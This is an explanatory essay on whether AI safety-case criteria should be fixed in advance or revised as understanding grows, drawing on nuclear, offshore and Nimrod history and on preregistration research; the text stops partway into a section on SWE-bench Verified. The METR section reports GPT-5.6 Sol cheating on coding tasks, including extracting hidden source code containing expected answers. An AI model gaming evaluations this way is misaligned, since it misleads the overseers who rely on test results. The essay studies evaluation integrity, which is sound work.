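# Should AI safety criteria be fixed in advance or revised as understanding grows?

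## What is a safety case, and which parts of it can be fixed in advance?

A safety case sets out the reasons, and the evidence behind them, for believing that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers in nuclear power, defence, offshore oil and the railways have long written safety cases. More recently, developers and public bodies have started to adapt the practice to artificial intelligence (AI), and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) began a research programme on this in 2024. But a company must decide whether to release an AI model before anyone fully understands what the model can do. It can write down beforehand what will count as safe enough, so that others can hold it to that standard, or it can revise its tests and standards as it learns more, because the early ones may measure the wrong thing.

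The models at issue are frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses "deployment" to mean releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. Deployment ranges from offering access through a company's own website to publishing the model for anyone to download. A safeguard is a measure that makes misuse or misbehaviour less likely or less harmful, such as a filter on the model's answers, a limit on who may use it, or a monitor that flags suspicious requests.

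Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. Developers often pair them with a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which they require stronger safeguards. An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to have specified safeguards in place, or to stop work, once a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI built their published safety policies around thresholds. Buhl and colleagues call such a policy a safety framework. They distinguish the framework, which covers all of a company's frontier models, from a safety case, which concerns one system and has to justify the framework's thresholds as well as show that the company kept to them.

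### Claim, argument and evidence

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition of a safety case from a British military standard, Defence Standard 00-56, which ties the judgement of safety to "a specific application in a specific operating environment". This restriction matters for AI because a developer may have a sound case for a model that it runs on its own computers with monitoring, but no case for the same model once strangers can download it and switch the monitoring off.

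*The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation for its inspectors, describes a safety case in terms of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that someone can show to be true or false with appropriate confidence. The guide's example is that nuclear fuel "maintains its integrity as a barrier to fission product release", both in normal operation and during anticipated faults. Evidence is the facts offered in support of a claim, such as calculations, experimental results and operating records. An argument is the explanation of why the evidence supports the claim, and under what assumptions. For instance, a laboratory test of fuel at one temperature supports the claim only if there is also a reason to expect the reactor to stay near that temperature. Large claims usually break down into smaller ones, each with its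 own argument and evidence.

The argument is the easiest part to leave out. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) found an AI example in which the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattack rested directly on evidence, with no reasoning to connect the two. Buhl and colleagues similarly argue that a developer who only lists the tests it ran or the standards it followed has not yet written a safety case, because it has not explained why these show that the system is safe enough. Until it does, the reader should assume that the system is unsafe.

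Buhl and colleagues also sketch what a case for a frontier model might contain. The objective is to keep the yearly probability that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such an event, and they break this claim down into a series of capabilities that the model must not have. The assumptions include a margin for improvement after release, which covers a year of better prompting and supporting software as well as some further training. If the model improves by more than this margin, the developer must prepare a new case. Staying within the margin is therefore a validity condition, a fact that must remain true for the safety argument to hold and whose failure reopens the argument. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that a real case of this shape would be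 adequate. It shows how much a safety case depends on its argument, since nobody could infer a one-in-ten-million risk directly from test scores.

### From British reactors to the North Sea

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry. According to Habli and colleagues, the industry adopted them in 1965 in response to the 1957 fire at Windscale, a reactor site in north-west England. Wilkinson (2002) explains in *Safety Cases* that under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 a plant needs a licence before it can operate, and a standard condition of that licence requires the operator to produce and maintain an adequate safety case.

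This departed from an older way of regulating. Wilkinson, who worked on offshore safety for the Australian government, explains the difference with two British factory laws. The Power Press Regulations 1965 were prescriptive, meaning that the regulator chose the solution. They forbade anyone to use a press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. The Factories Act 1961 was goal-setting. It required employers to fence every dangerous part of their machinery securely, and left them to work out which parts were dangerous and how to fence them. According to Habli and colleagues, the reasoning behind goal-setting is that operators know their own systems best and that detailed rules fall behind in an industry that changes quickly.

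Britain first regulated offshore oil safety through prescriptive rules, and *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* (Paterson, 2011) shows how long they took to write. In December 1965 the drilling rig Sea Gem sank in the North Sea and thirteen people died. The inquiry recommended a detailed statutory code, and Parliament passed an Act in 1971 to make one possible. Legislators left the details to secondary legislation so that officials could update them quickly as technology changed, but officials took about eight years to produce the full set. The first substantive health and safety regulations appeared in 1976, and those on controlling oil wells came last, in 1980, when several of the largest North Sea fields were already producing. In 1972 a committee under Lord Robens, reporting on workplace safety in general, had objected that detailed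 rules produced too much law, much of it irrelevant to real problems, and encouraged the belief that safety was the government's job.

On 6 July 1988 a leak of hydrocarbons on the Piper Alpha platform led to explosions and a fire that killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. His report, published on 12 November 1990, made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them at once (Barrell, 1992). The main one, as the government described it to the House of Commons (Hansard, 1990), was that operators should carry out formal and comprehensive safety assessments of their own installations. They would present these to the regulator as a safety case, which the regulator would keep under continuous review. Since the resulting regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, it has been an offence to operate an offshore installation without a safety case that the regulator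 has accepted.

Operators write the safety case themselves and choose their own methods. Once the regulator accepts it, Wilkinson points out, their description of how they manage safety becomes binding law for that installation, and running it any other way is an offence. *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 Post Implementation Review* (2020), by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes how cases have been updated since 2005. An operator keeps one safety case for the whole life of the installation, reviews it thoroughly every five years, and submits any "material change" for acceptance before making it. Operators previously needed a new case every three years. The reform cut the number of submissions over a typical 25-year life from about 16 to 6.

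AI developers who adopt safety cases are borrowing a respected method whose benefit nobody has measured well. Wilkinson does give examples of hazards that operators found only because they had to write a case. One operator discovered long stretches of pressure-relief pipe without emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million fixing this. In HSE's review, the great majority of those surveyed thought the regime was the most effective way to control major offshore hazards, but they were the operators, safety representatives and regulators who work within it. Habli and colleagues cite critics who see no robust evidence that safety cases improve safety, and they concede that industries adopt them because they look reasonable. A safety case can also become mere paperwork, as a review found after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006.

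### Writing the case in stages

A nuclear operator starts its safety case long before the plant is built. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide sets out a typical sequence of stages, though the regulator doesn't require operators to follow it. At the concept stage, the case is mainly "a statement of future intent, claims and principles", with little evidence. Before construction, the operator must show that the detailed design will meet the safety objectives. It normally freezes the design at this point, and any later change goes through formal change control so that someone considers its effect on safety. Before asking to start up, the operator adds evidence from the finished plant, often from trial runs without radioactive material.

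During operation, the operator must update the case to reflect modifications, equipment failures and better understanding of the plant. Periodic reviews compare it with the plant's condition, new standards and operating experience. Some cases are valid only for a set period because the operator knows that an ageing process will require it to recheck its reasoning. After decommissioning, the operator produces a final version to demonstrate that nothing on the site still presents a danger from ionising radiation. At each stage the operator may carry an unresolved question forward, but according to the guide this brings increasing regulatory risk.

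So a safety case is not inherently fixed, and Feakins and colleagues complain that much of the work on AI has lost sight of this. They say researchers tend to put the case together once the model is ready for release, and to base it on tests that found no dangerous behaviour. Aircraft engines, by contrast, are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and the tests before release are one step among many. This criticism seems right about training, since a developer that first writes its case at release can no longer use it to guide how it trains the model.

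They also object to a proposal to turn AI safety arguments into standards, arguing that standards are rigid whereas safety cases are "dynamic documents". Practice in older industries only partly supports this objection. A design freeze or an accepted offshore safety case does not bind every developer, as a general standard would, but it does hold an operator to something it wrote earlier, in a document that everyone expects to change.

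### Five things a developer can fix

A pre-specified criterion is a claim, test, pass mark or consequence that someone writes down before anyone knows the results it will judge. In an adaptive evaluation, the evaluators change their tests or criteria in response to what they have learned about the system. A developer need not choose one or the other for the whole safety case, because there are five different things it can fix:

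- the claim, together with the level of risk that counts as acceptable
- the capability threshold
- the test and its scoring rule
- the consequence of passing or failing
- the procedure for changing any of these

British nuclear regulation fixes the claim that a safety case must support and leaves most of the rest open. Operators must show that they have reduced risks to "as low as reasonably practicable", which in practice means adopting further safety measures unless these are grossly disproportionate. The regulator has numerical targets to help it judge the result, but operators use widely varying methods to show that they meet the standard. An AI developer could likewise fix a number in advance, such as the one in ten million in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, and decide later which tests are relevant to it.

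A company can also adopt a capability threshold in good faith years before it knows how to measure the capability. For example, Habli and colleagues cite a threshold that a model reaches if it could significantly enable a non-expert to develop known biological threats. That wording doesn't specify which tasks to test the model on or what score would show that it had reached the threshold.

The power press rule is an example of a fixed test. It specified who had to check what, and when, without naming any acceptable level of risk. AI evaluators do something similar when they run the same set of tasks under identical conditions on every new model. They can then compare scores over time, even if nobody has agreed which score should stop a release.

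Under offshore law, an operator may not run an installation without an accepted safety case. Parliament could fix this consequence in advance, even for platforms that nobody had yet designed, although the content of each case differs between installations. The 2005 regulations let an operator propose revisions to its case at any point in the installation's life, but the operator must get a material change accepted before making it.

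The five parts can be fixed separately, so a firm commitment to one can bind nobody in practice if someone can still change another. The clearest example is a pass mark without a scoring rule.

### One example in three versions

In an invented example, a developer claims that its new model does not help novices break into company networks through known software flaws. By "does not help" it means that access to the model raises a novice's chance of success by no more than one percentage point. The developer sets its capability threshold at the point where the model can carry out the main steps of such an attack unaided. To test whether the model has reached that point, the developer prepares 100 tasks, each a small practice network with a flaw to exploit, and sets a pass mark of under 10% of tasks solved.

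The argument linking the score to the claim is that a model that rarely completes these attacks itself can't help a beginner much. This may be wrong, because a model might explain an attack well to a person but still fail to carry it out.

Even if the argument holds, the 10% pass mark alone doesn't determine whether a model passes. Suppose the model has a 3% chance of solving any given task on each independent try. With one try per task, it will solve about 3 tasks out of 100. With ten tries per task, and credit for a single success, the expected number is 100 × (1 − 0.97¹⁰), or about 26, so the same model would pass under the first scoring rule and fail under the second. The number of tasks matters too. A model that solves 8 out of 100 has passed, but if the tasks are a random sample of the attacks in question, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from roughly 4% to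 15%. Someone has to decide whether the score itself or the upper end of that range must fall below 10%, and the decision means more if they make it before the test.

The developer could organise the whole exercise in three ways.

| | Fully fixed | Fully adaptive | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and acceptable risk | At most one percentage point of help to a novice | Staff reword the claim as they learn more | As in the fixed version |
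| Capability threshold | Model carries out the main steps unaided | Staff redraw it during testing | As in the fixed version |
| Test and scoring rule | 100 named tasks, ten tries each, one set of tools; the score itself must be under 10% | Evaluators alter tasks, tools and pass mark as they go | Ten tries and the 10% mark stay; tasks and tools may change |
| Consequence | Pass: public release. Fail: no release until filters and access limits are in place | Managers decide once they have seen the results | As in the fixed version |
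| Procedure for change | No changes for this model | No written procedure | Evaluators may add stronger tools at any time; only an outside reviewer, who has not seen the model's results, may remove tasks |

Suppose the model solves 7 of 100 tasks, but before release an evaluator discovers that it solves 14 with better hacking software. In the fully fixed version, the developer named the tools in advance, so the score remains 7% and the developer releases the model to the public. In the fully adaptive version, the evaluators can adopt the better software and advise against release, but they don't have to, and the managers don't have to listen. In the mixed version, evaluators can use the new software, so the score is 14% and the developer holds the model back until it has added the safeguards.

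Suppose instead that the model solves 12 tasks, and an engineer then notices that the solutions to 4 of them were in a file the model could find. The model fails under the fully fixed version, even though a third of its successes were worthless. Under the fully adaptive version, the team drops the 4 tasks, counts 8 solved out of 96, or 8.3%, and releases the model. Dropping those tasks is legitimate, but the team looked for faults only among the tasks the model had solved. In the mixed version, the outside reviewer checks all 100 tasks without knowing which ones the model solved, and removes the 4 leaked tasks and 20 others that are too badly built for anyone to solve. The model has then solved 8 of the remaining 76 tasks, or 10.5%, and fails.

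## What does fixing the criteria before the results protect against?

In the fully adaptive version of the hacking test, the team turned a fail into a pass by looking for faulty tasks only among those the model had solved. Preventing this kind of selection is the best-known reason for a developer to fix its criteria in advance. A promise made beforehand also lets outsiders check whether the developer kept it, and can push the developer to build safeguards before a model needs them.

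These arguments don't all require the same kind of commitment. To rule out choosing a convenient analysis, a developer has to fix the scoring rule in detail, but it can keep the rule confidential by giving it to a third party. Outsiders can check a promise only if they can see it and it is worded precisely enough to settle whether the model has reached the threshold. A deadline for safeguards can work with a fairly rough threshold, as long as the developer sets it early.

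### Choosing the scoring rule afterwards

Suppose a model is dangerous, and a developer can think of five defensible rules for scoring its tests, each with a 10% chance of passing it by mistake. The rules might differ in how many tries the model gets, which tools it may use, or which tasks count as faulty. If the developer picks one rule beforehand, the chance of a wrong pass is 10%. If the developer may score the model under all five rules and report the best result, the model passes unless every rule fails it. If the rules' errors are independent, all five fail the model with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance of a wrong pass is about 41%.

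Real scoring rules would not be independent, because they would score the same model on much the same answers. If all five always agreed, choosing between them would gain the developer nothing, and the chance of a wrong pass would stay at 10%. Suppose instead that the rules all agree half the time and err independently the other half. The chance of a wrong pass is then half of 10% plus half of 41%, or about 25%. Correlation therefore lowers the chance of a wrong pass, but a developer can raise it again by considering more rules. With a dozen rules in the same case, it returns to 41%.

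A developer can truthfully announce that its model passed whether it chose the rule before or after seeing the results, and a reader who sees only the announcement can't tell which it did. Suppose that one in five tested models is dangerous, and that under any single rule a safe model has a 90% chance of passing and a dangerous model has a 10% chance. About 1 in 37 of the models that pass is dangerous if developers choose the rule beforehand, compared with about 1 in 11 if they pick the most favorable of five independent rules after seeing the results.

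A developer could also avoid the problem by publishing all five results, or by requiring the model to pass under every rule. But the second option would reject more safe models. If each rule has a 10% chance of wrongly failing a safe model, and the errors are again independent, 41% of safe models will fail at least one. So someone has to decide in advance how to combine the results as well as how to score them.

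The way a test is scored can change what it shows about a dangerous skill. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) discusses a virology troubleshooting test written by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. OpenAI gave its o3 model a version in which each question had a single correct choice, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio later tested both models in a harder format, where they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. There is no reason to think that OpenAI chose its format to hide the improvement, since SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out. But a developer that had both results could truthfully have reported either one.

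### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). It used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR detected more cheating than it had from any public model it had tested with the same software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

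The result depended on how METR scored these attempts. When it counted them as failures, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). When it discarded them, the estimate rose to 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours. If a developer had, hypothetically, promised extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have stayed below the threshold under the first scoring rule and crossed it under the other two.

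METR's standard rule was already to count cheating as failure, so nobody could accuse it of choosing 11.3 hours to suit OpenAI. Yet it considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. Each way of scoring has a weakness. Counting cheating as failure may understate a model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. Counting them as successes credits the model with solving problems it got around, and gives a figure well beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

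METR therefore relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It did not believe that the model would enable fully automated AI research or that it met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

The fixed rule kept the evaluators from picking whichever of the three numbers was most convenient, but it could not ensure that the number it selected was a good measurement. If the rule had been written before anyone had seen models cheat, it might not have mentioned cheating, and the evaluators would have had to choose after seeing all three results. Even a rule that covers cheating works best when cheating is rare enough to make little difference to the score.

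### Evidence from psychology and medicine

Scientists have faced the same problem for longer. Many now preregister their studies, which means they file a dated copy of their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect any data. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) showed why this might be necessary. They simulated experiments with no real effect, where a standard statistical test should find one only 5% of the time. When the simulated researcher had the ordinary freedom to choose between two related outcome measures, the rate of false findings rose to 9.5%. It reached 61% with three more ordinary freedoms: adding participants after a disappointing result, adjusting for gender, and dropping one of three experimental conditions.

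They also analyzed real data with similar flexibility. In that analysis, students who had listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" came out almost a year and a half younger than students who had listened to another song, a statistically significant difference. The simulations and this absurd result show that flexible analysis can produce false findings, but not how often scientists use it this way or whether preregistration stops them.

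In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had supported between 1970 and 2012. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published later, after researchers had begun to declare their outcomes in a public register. Industry co-sponsorship was unrelated to the chance of a positive result, and the share of trials that used a placebo had not changed.

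For a registered report, a journal reviews the research plan and agrees to publish the study whatever it finds. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers from the same period. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. The 96% is hard to believe because many psychology studies have low statistical power, so they would often miss an effect even if it existed. Scheel suggests in *Positive result rates in psychology* that researchers probably under-report negative results.

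Neither comparison can isolate the effect of fixing an analysis in advance, because nobody randomly assigned studies to be registered or not. Between the earlier and later heart trials, standard treatment improved, leaving less for new drugs to add, and reporting rules became stricter. Registered reports both restrict the analysis and stop journals from rejecting negative results. Researchers may also choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt, and many registered reports repeat earlier studies. Scheel and colleagues consider less publication bias and fewer false positives a plausible explanation, but don't claim to have proved it. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) found a smaller gap when they counted all kinds of preregistered psychology papers, with 64% reporting positive results, compared with 79% of papers that weren't preregistered.

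This evidence is also hard to apply to AI safety because scientists usually hope to find an effect, whereas a developer testing for dangerous capabilities usually hopes to find nothing. Finding nothing is easier, since a developer can get a reassuring score without any clever statistics, just by giving the model poor tools, too few tries or a badly worded prompt. Fixing only the pass mark in advance doesn't prevent this, so the criterion must also state how hard evaluators have to try to elicit the capability.

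### What critics of preregistration object to

Researchers often depart from the plans they register. In *Comparing Dream to Reality*, Claesen and colleagues (2021) examined the papers that earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. Of the 27 preregistered studies, only two followed their plans entirely, and only one of the other 25 disclosed all of its deviations.

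But a departure from the plan is not necessarily misconduct, and Claesen and colleagues could detect departures because they had the plan to compare against. Some researchers disclose their own changes. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, preregistered its protocol and lists where the final analysis differed. A developer could do the same with a safety evaluation, but someone with access to the original plan would still need to confirm that the list was complete.

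Szollosi and colleagues (2020) argue in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* that a statistical test is only as informative as the link between the test and the theory behind it, and that registering a prediction doesn't repair a weak theory. In a safety case, that link is the argument connecting a test score to the claim. In the hacking example, the argument depends on the assumption that a model that rarely completes attacks itself can't help a beginner much. If that is false, a developer can set its 100 tasks and 10% pass mark years ahead, follow them, and still release a dangerous model.

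This objection seems correct, but it doesn't make preregistration useless. A weak argument with a free choice of scoring rule is worse than a weak argument alone, as the 41% calculation shows. The objection does mean a developer can't cite the date on its plan as evidence that the plan was good.

### Can outsiders tell whether a promise was kept?

Fixing criteria in advance would help outsiders check a developer's conduct even if developers never analysed their results selectively. A government or a rival company may have no way of knowing how honest a developer is, but it can compare what the developer did with the criterion set beforehand. This only works if people who disagree about whether the model should be released interpret the criterion in the same way.

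Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, reports that critics find the thresholds in company policies too vague. OpenAI's 2023 policy, for example, referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons of mass destruction, and observers could reasonably disagree about what counts as meaningful. Pistillo contrasts this with British government guidance, which recommends thresholds based on "specific, testable observations". Observers with the same information should be able to agree whether a model has reached such a threshold.

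According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025. Nine of the policies contained capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. Unlike most of the others, xAI and Magic heavily emphasize numerical benchmarks. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds to keep flexibility while the understanding of risk is still developing. That is a reasonable motive, but the flexibility also makes it harder for outsiders to show that a company has broken its commitments.

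The wording of a safety framework matters more once the law requires developers to follow it. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, describe in it how they define and assess their thresholds, and comply with it. A developer whose framework says only that it will respond appropriately to serious risks could do almost anything and still comply. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further, since signatories agree to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one the model has not yet reached.

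Outsiders also need access to the evidence, because a precise threshold is of limited use to the public if the company can decide whether they learn that a model has crossed it. UK AISI argues that independent evaluators can check companies' claims about capabilities and safety without the companies' conflicts of interest. However, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

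### Getting safeguards ready in time

Suppose a company needs nine months to build a reliable filter and monitoring system, and its evaluators finish testing a model six weeks before the planned launch. If managers only then decide what score is too high, they have a strong incentive to call the model's score acceptable, because otherwise they would have to delay the launch by more than seven months. If they had set the threshold two years earlier and watched successive models approach it, they could have started work on the safeguards in time.

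If-then commitments should produce this effect because they tie a deadline to an event the developer can partly foresee. Under the version of OpenAI's policy that METR surveyed, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them even during development. Under this kind of pressure, Anthropic built classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous content.

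Forecasts make the deadline more useful. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) asks developers to estimate when a model in the same family might reach the next important threshold, so that people outside the company can prepare as well. The estimate can be fairly imprecise, because a developer that finishes its filter six months early has spent money sooner than necessary, which is usually a smaller mistake than finishing six months late.

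The weakness of this argument is that a burdensome consequence gives the developer a motive not to discover that its model has reached the threshold. The developer can shorten the tests or put little effort into bringing out the model's full ability. A firm commitment to build safeguards may therefore lead to worse testing, unless the developer has also committed to thorough tests or lets outsiders run them.

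### Proposals to preregister safety evaluations

The most concrete proposal for applying preregistration to dangerous-capability evaluations is STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues' checklist of 28 criteria for how companies report chemical and biological tests. One criterion requires the developer to state which results would have changed its conclusion about the model's risk. To meet it fully, the developer must also say whether it registered this interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party.

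In their invented example, the developer tells the British and American government AI institutes in advance that it will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One is that the model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks, and another is that it raises novices' success rate by at least 30 percentage points. The rule specifies how to combine the test results, whereas a separate pass mark for each test would not. The developer may still change its interpretation after seeing the data, but it must say so.

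Reed and colleagues checked the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, and none met this criterion. OpenAI used indicative thresholds internally. Anthropic published a threshold for each test, but its report did not say how the results would combine to give a higher or lower level of risk. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before STREAM existed, so they don't show whether the companies would refuse to meet the criterion if asked. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole. They want developers to register indicative results that would signal a higher risk, without having to commit to acting on them mechanically.

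Other proposals cover different parts of the process. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) checks whether evaluators registered a test's design before building it, including how they would select tasks. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) sets out a preregistered protocol for studying release decisions, so that nobody can tune the thresholds after seeing the outcomes, but it reports no experiment. *Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes that developers state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations. This comes closer to answering Szollosi and colleagues because it exposes both the argument and the scoring rule to criticism.

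Preregistration is at least feasible for tests of AI capabilities. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked its predictions, pass marks, prompts and scoring scripts before collecting any data on three frontier models. It kept the original file unchanged even if a criterion later turned out to have a real flaw. No release decision depended on the outcome, however, and nobody appears to have tested whether preregistering a dangerous-capability evaluation changes which models pass.

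The closest experiment concerns research that uses language models to classify data. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, point out that ordinary preregistration offers little protection here, because anyone can privately run a released model, find the settings that give the desired answer, and then register a plan. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) tries to address this by asking researchers to disclose how many prompts they tried and which models they tested. Thomas and colleagues instead propose that researchers register their plan before the model they will use is released.

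Researchers tested whether combinations of prompts and settings that produce a false effect on one language model also do so on the next model released. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model had to say whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, when presumably none were. In the other, it had to judge which of two days' food diaries contained fewer calories, when neither day was lower on average. They ran 11 combinations on 20 models. A combination that produced a false effect on one model did not do so on the next in 73.9% of cases on the first task and 72.7% on the second. They also registered the experiment in March 2026 and repeated it on the first eligible model released afterwards. Of the seven combinations that had produced a false effect on the previous model, six did not do so on the new one.

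A developer could do the same by registering its tests with a third party before it starts training a model. Registering them just before the final evaluation would protect less, because its staff may already have tried the tests on unfinished versions. Even registering them before training would not protect completely, since roughly a quarter of the false effects in the main experiment carried over to the next model.

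## How do arguments and tests that were fixed early turn out wrong?

A test registered before training begins can still be a bad one. The argument that connects its score to the claim may rest on a false assumption. Even when the argument is sound, the test may contain mistakes, produce its result too late, or stop working because models have changed.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, refuelled from a tanker on its way to a mission over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes later the crew reported fire and smoke warnings, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. They turned towards Kandahar, but the aircraft exploded in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a pipe carrying very hot air, most likely after overflowing during the refuelling. The danger came from design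 decisions the manufacturers made in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

The Nimrod's manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the aircraft's safety case with a Ministry of Defence project team between 2001 and 2005, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. After Nimrod XV230 was lost, the government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. In its executive summary, which a training company has republished as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire hazard and prevented the loss.

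BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and did not tell its customer how many it had left. The project team then rated one of these hazards "Tolerable", and it later destroyed XV230. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports. In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave added that nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped to write the safety case, and that very few of them knew it existed.

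He traced these failures to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed. A fleet with a 2% annual risk of losing an aircraft to a fire like this would still have a 55% chance of going 30 years without such a loss. Much of the record also came from different conditions. The permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989, the aircraft were ageing, and the air force had begun to fly them much more heavily. There had been warnings too. Fuel leaks had occurred in the 1970s and 1980s, and in November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, a hot-air duct of the same type burst on another Nimrod.

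BAE and the ministry wrote the case decades after the aircraft entered service, so this is not a straightforward example of a criterion fixed too early, but they had settled the conclusion in advance. An AI developer would make a similar mistake if it argued that a new model was safe because its earlier models had caused no disasters, while giving the new one more freedom to act on its own.

### Does arguing for safety invite bias?

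Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thinks the Nimrod's problem can arise in any safety case. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016) and other papers, she argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and tend to overlook evidence against it, which psychologists call confirmation bias. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a related danger, a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety and spend little time making the system safer.

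Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says research has shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias. Feakins and colleagues report that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has raised the same objection to safety cases for AI. He thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead.

Defenders of safety cases accept part of this criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) reject some objections because they rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write the case only at the end of development, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. Wilkinson, reviewing Leveson's paper, found useful reminders of the method's limits but no demonstration that safety cases don't work.

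In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), a contributor to an engineering mailing list stated the disagreement more precisely. He interpreted Leveson as claiming that engineers are more likely to declare an unsafe system safe under a safety-case regime than under one where they carry out a checklist of specific protective measures. Settling this would require comparing the accident records of similar industries under the two regimes and allowing for their other differences. The Nimrod review can't provide that comparison because it covers a single regime at its worst.

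The usual remedy is to have someone argue against the case. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) advise developers to search vigorously for "defeaters", meaning reasons a claim might be false or the evidence might not support it, and to record each one and how they resolved it. In the hacking example, a reviewer might record before the test that the model could coach a person through an attack. The reviewer could then require a second experiment, in which novices attempt the tasks with the model's help.

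But the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser too. A critic has to read the case, have the expertise to find its faults, and be able to withhold approval. Haddon-Cave, citing the safety engineer Tim Kelly, noted that people with the skills to challenge a case are too often missing. He also proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", to remind everyone that the purpose was to manage risk rather than to assume safety. According to Feakins and colleagues, the ministry later considered risk cases and rejected them. Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable tools", provided that the people who operate the equipment help to write them.

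Leveson seems right that developers have an incentive to reach a favourable conclusion. Fixing a pass mark in advance doesn't remove this incentive, because the developer usually also chooses the test.

### Mistakes in the test itself

The clearest recent example of a defective test is SWE-bench Verified, which measures ordinary programming rather than a dangerous capability. A model tries to fix 500 real software problems, and automatic checks determine whether each fix works. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, after software developers had screened an older one for bad problems.

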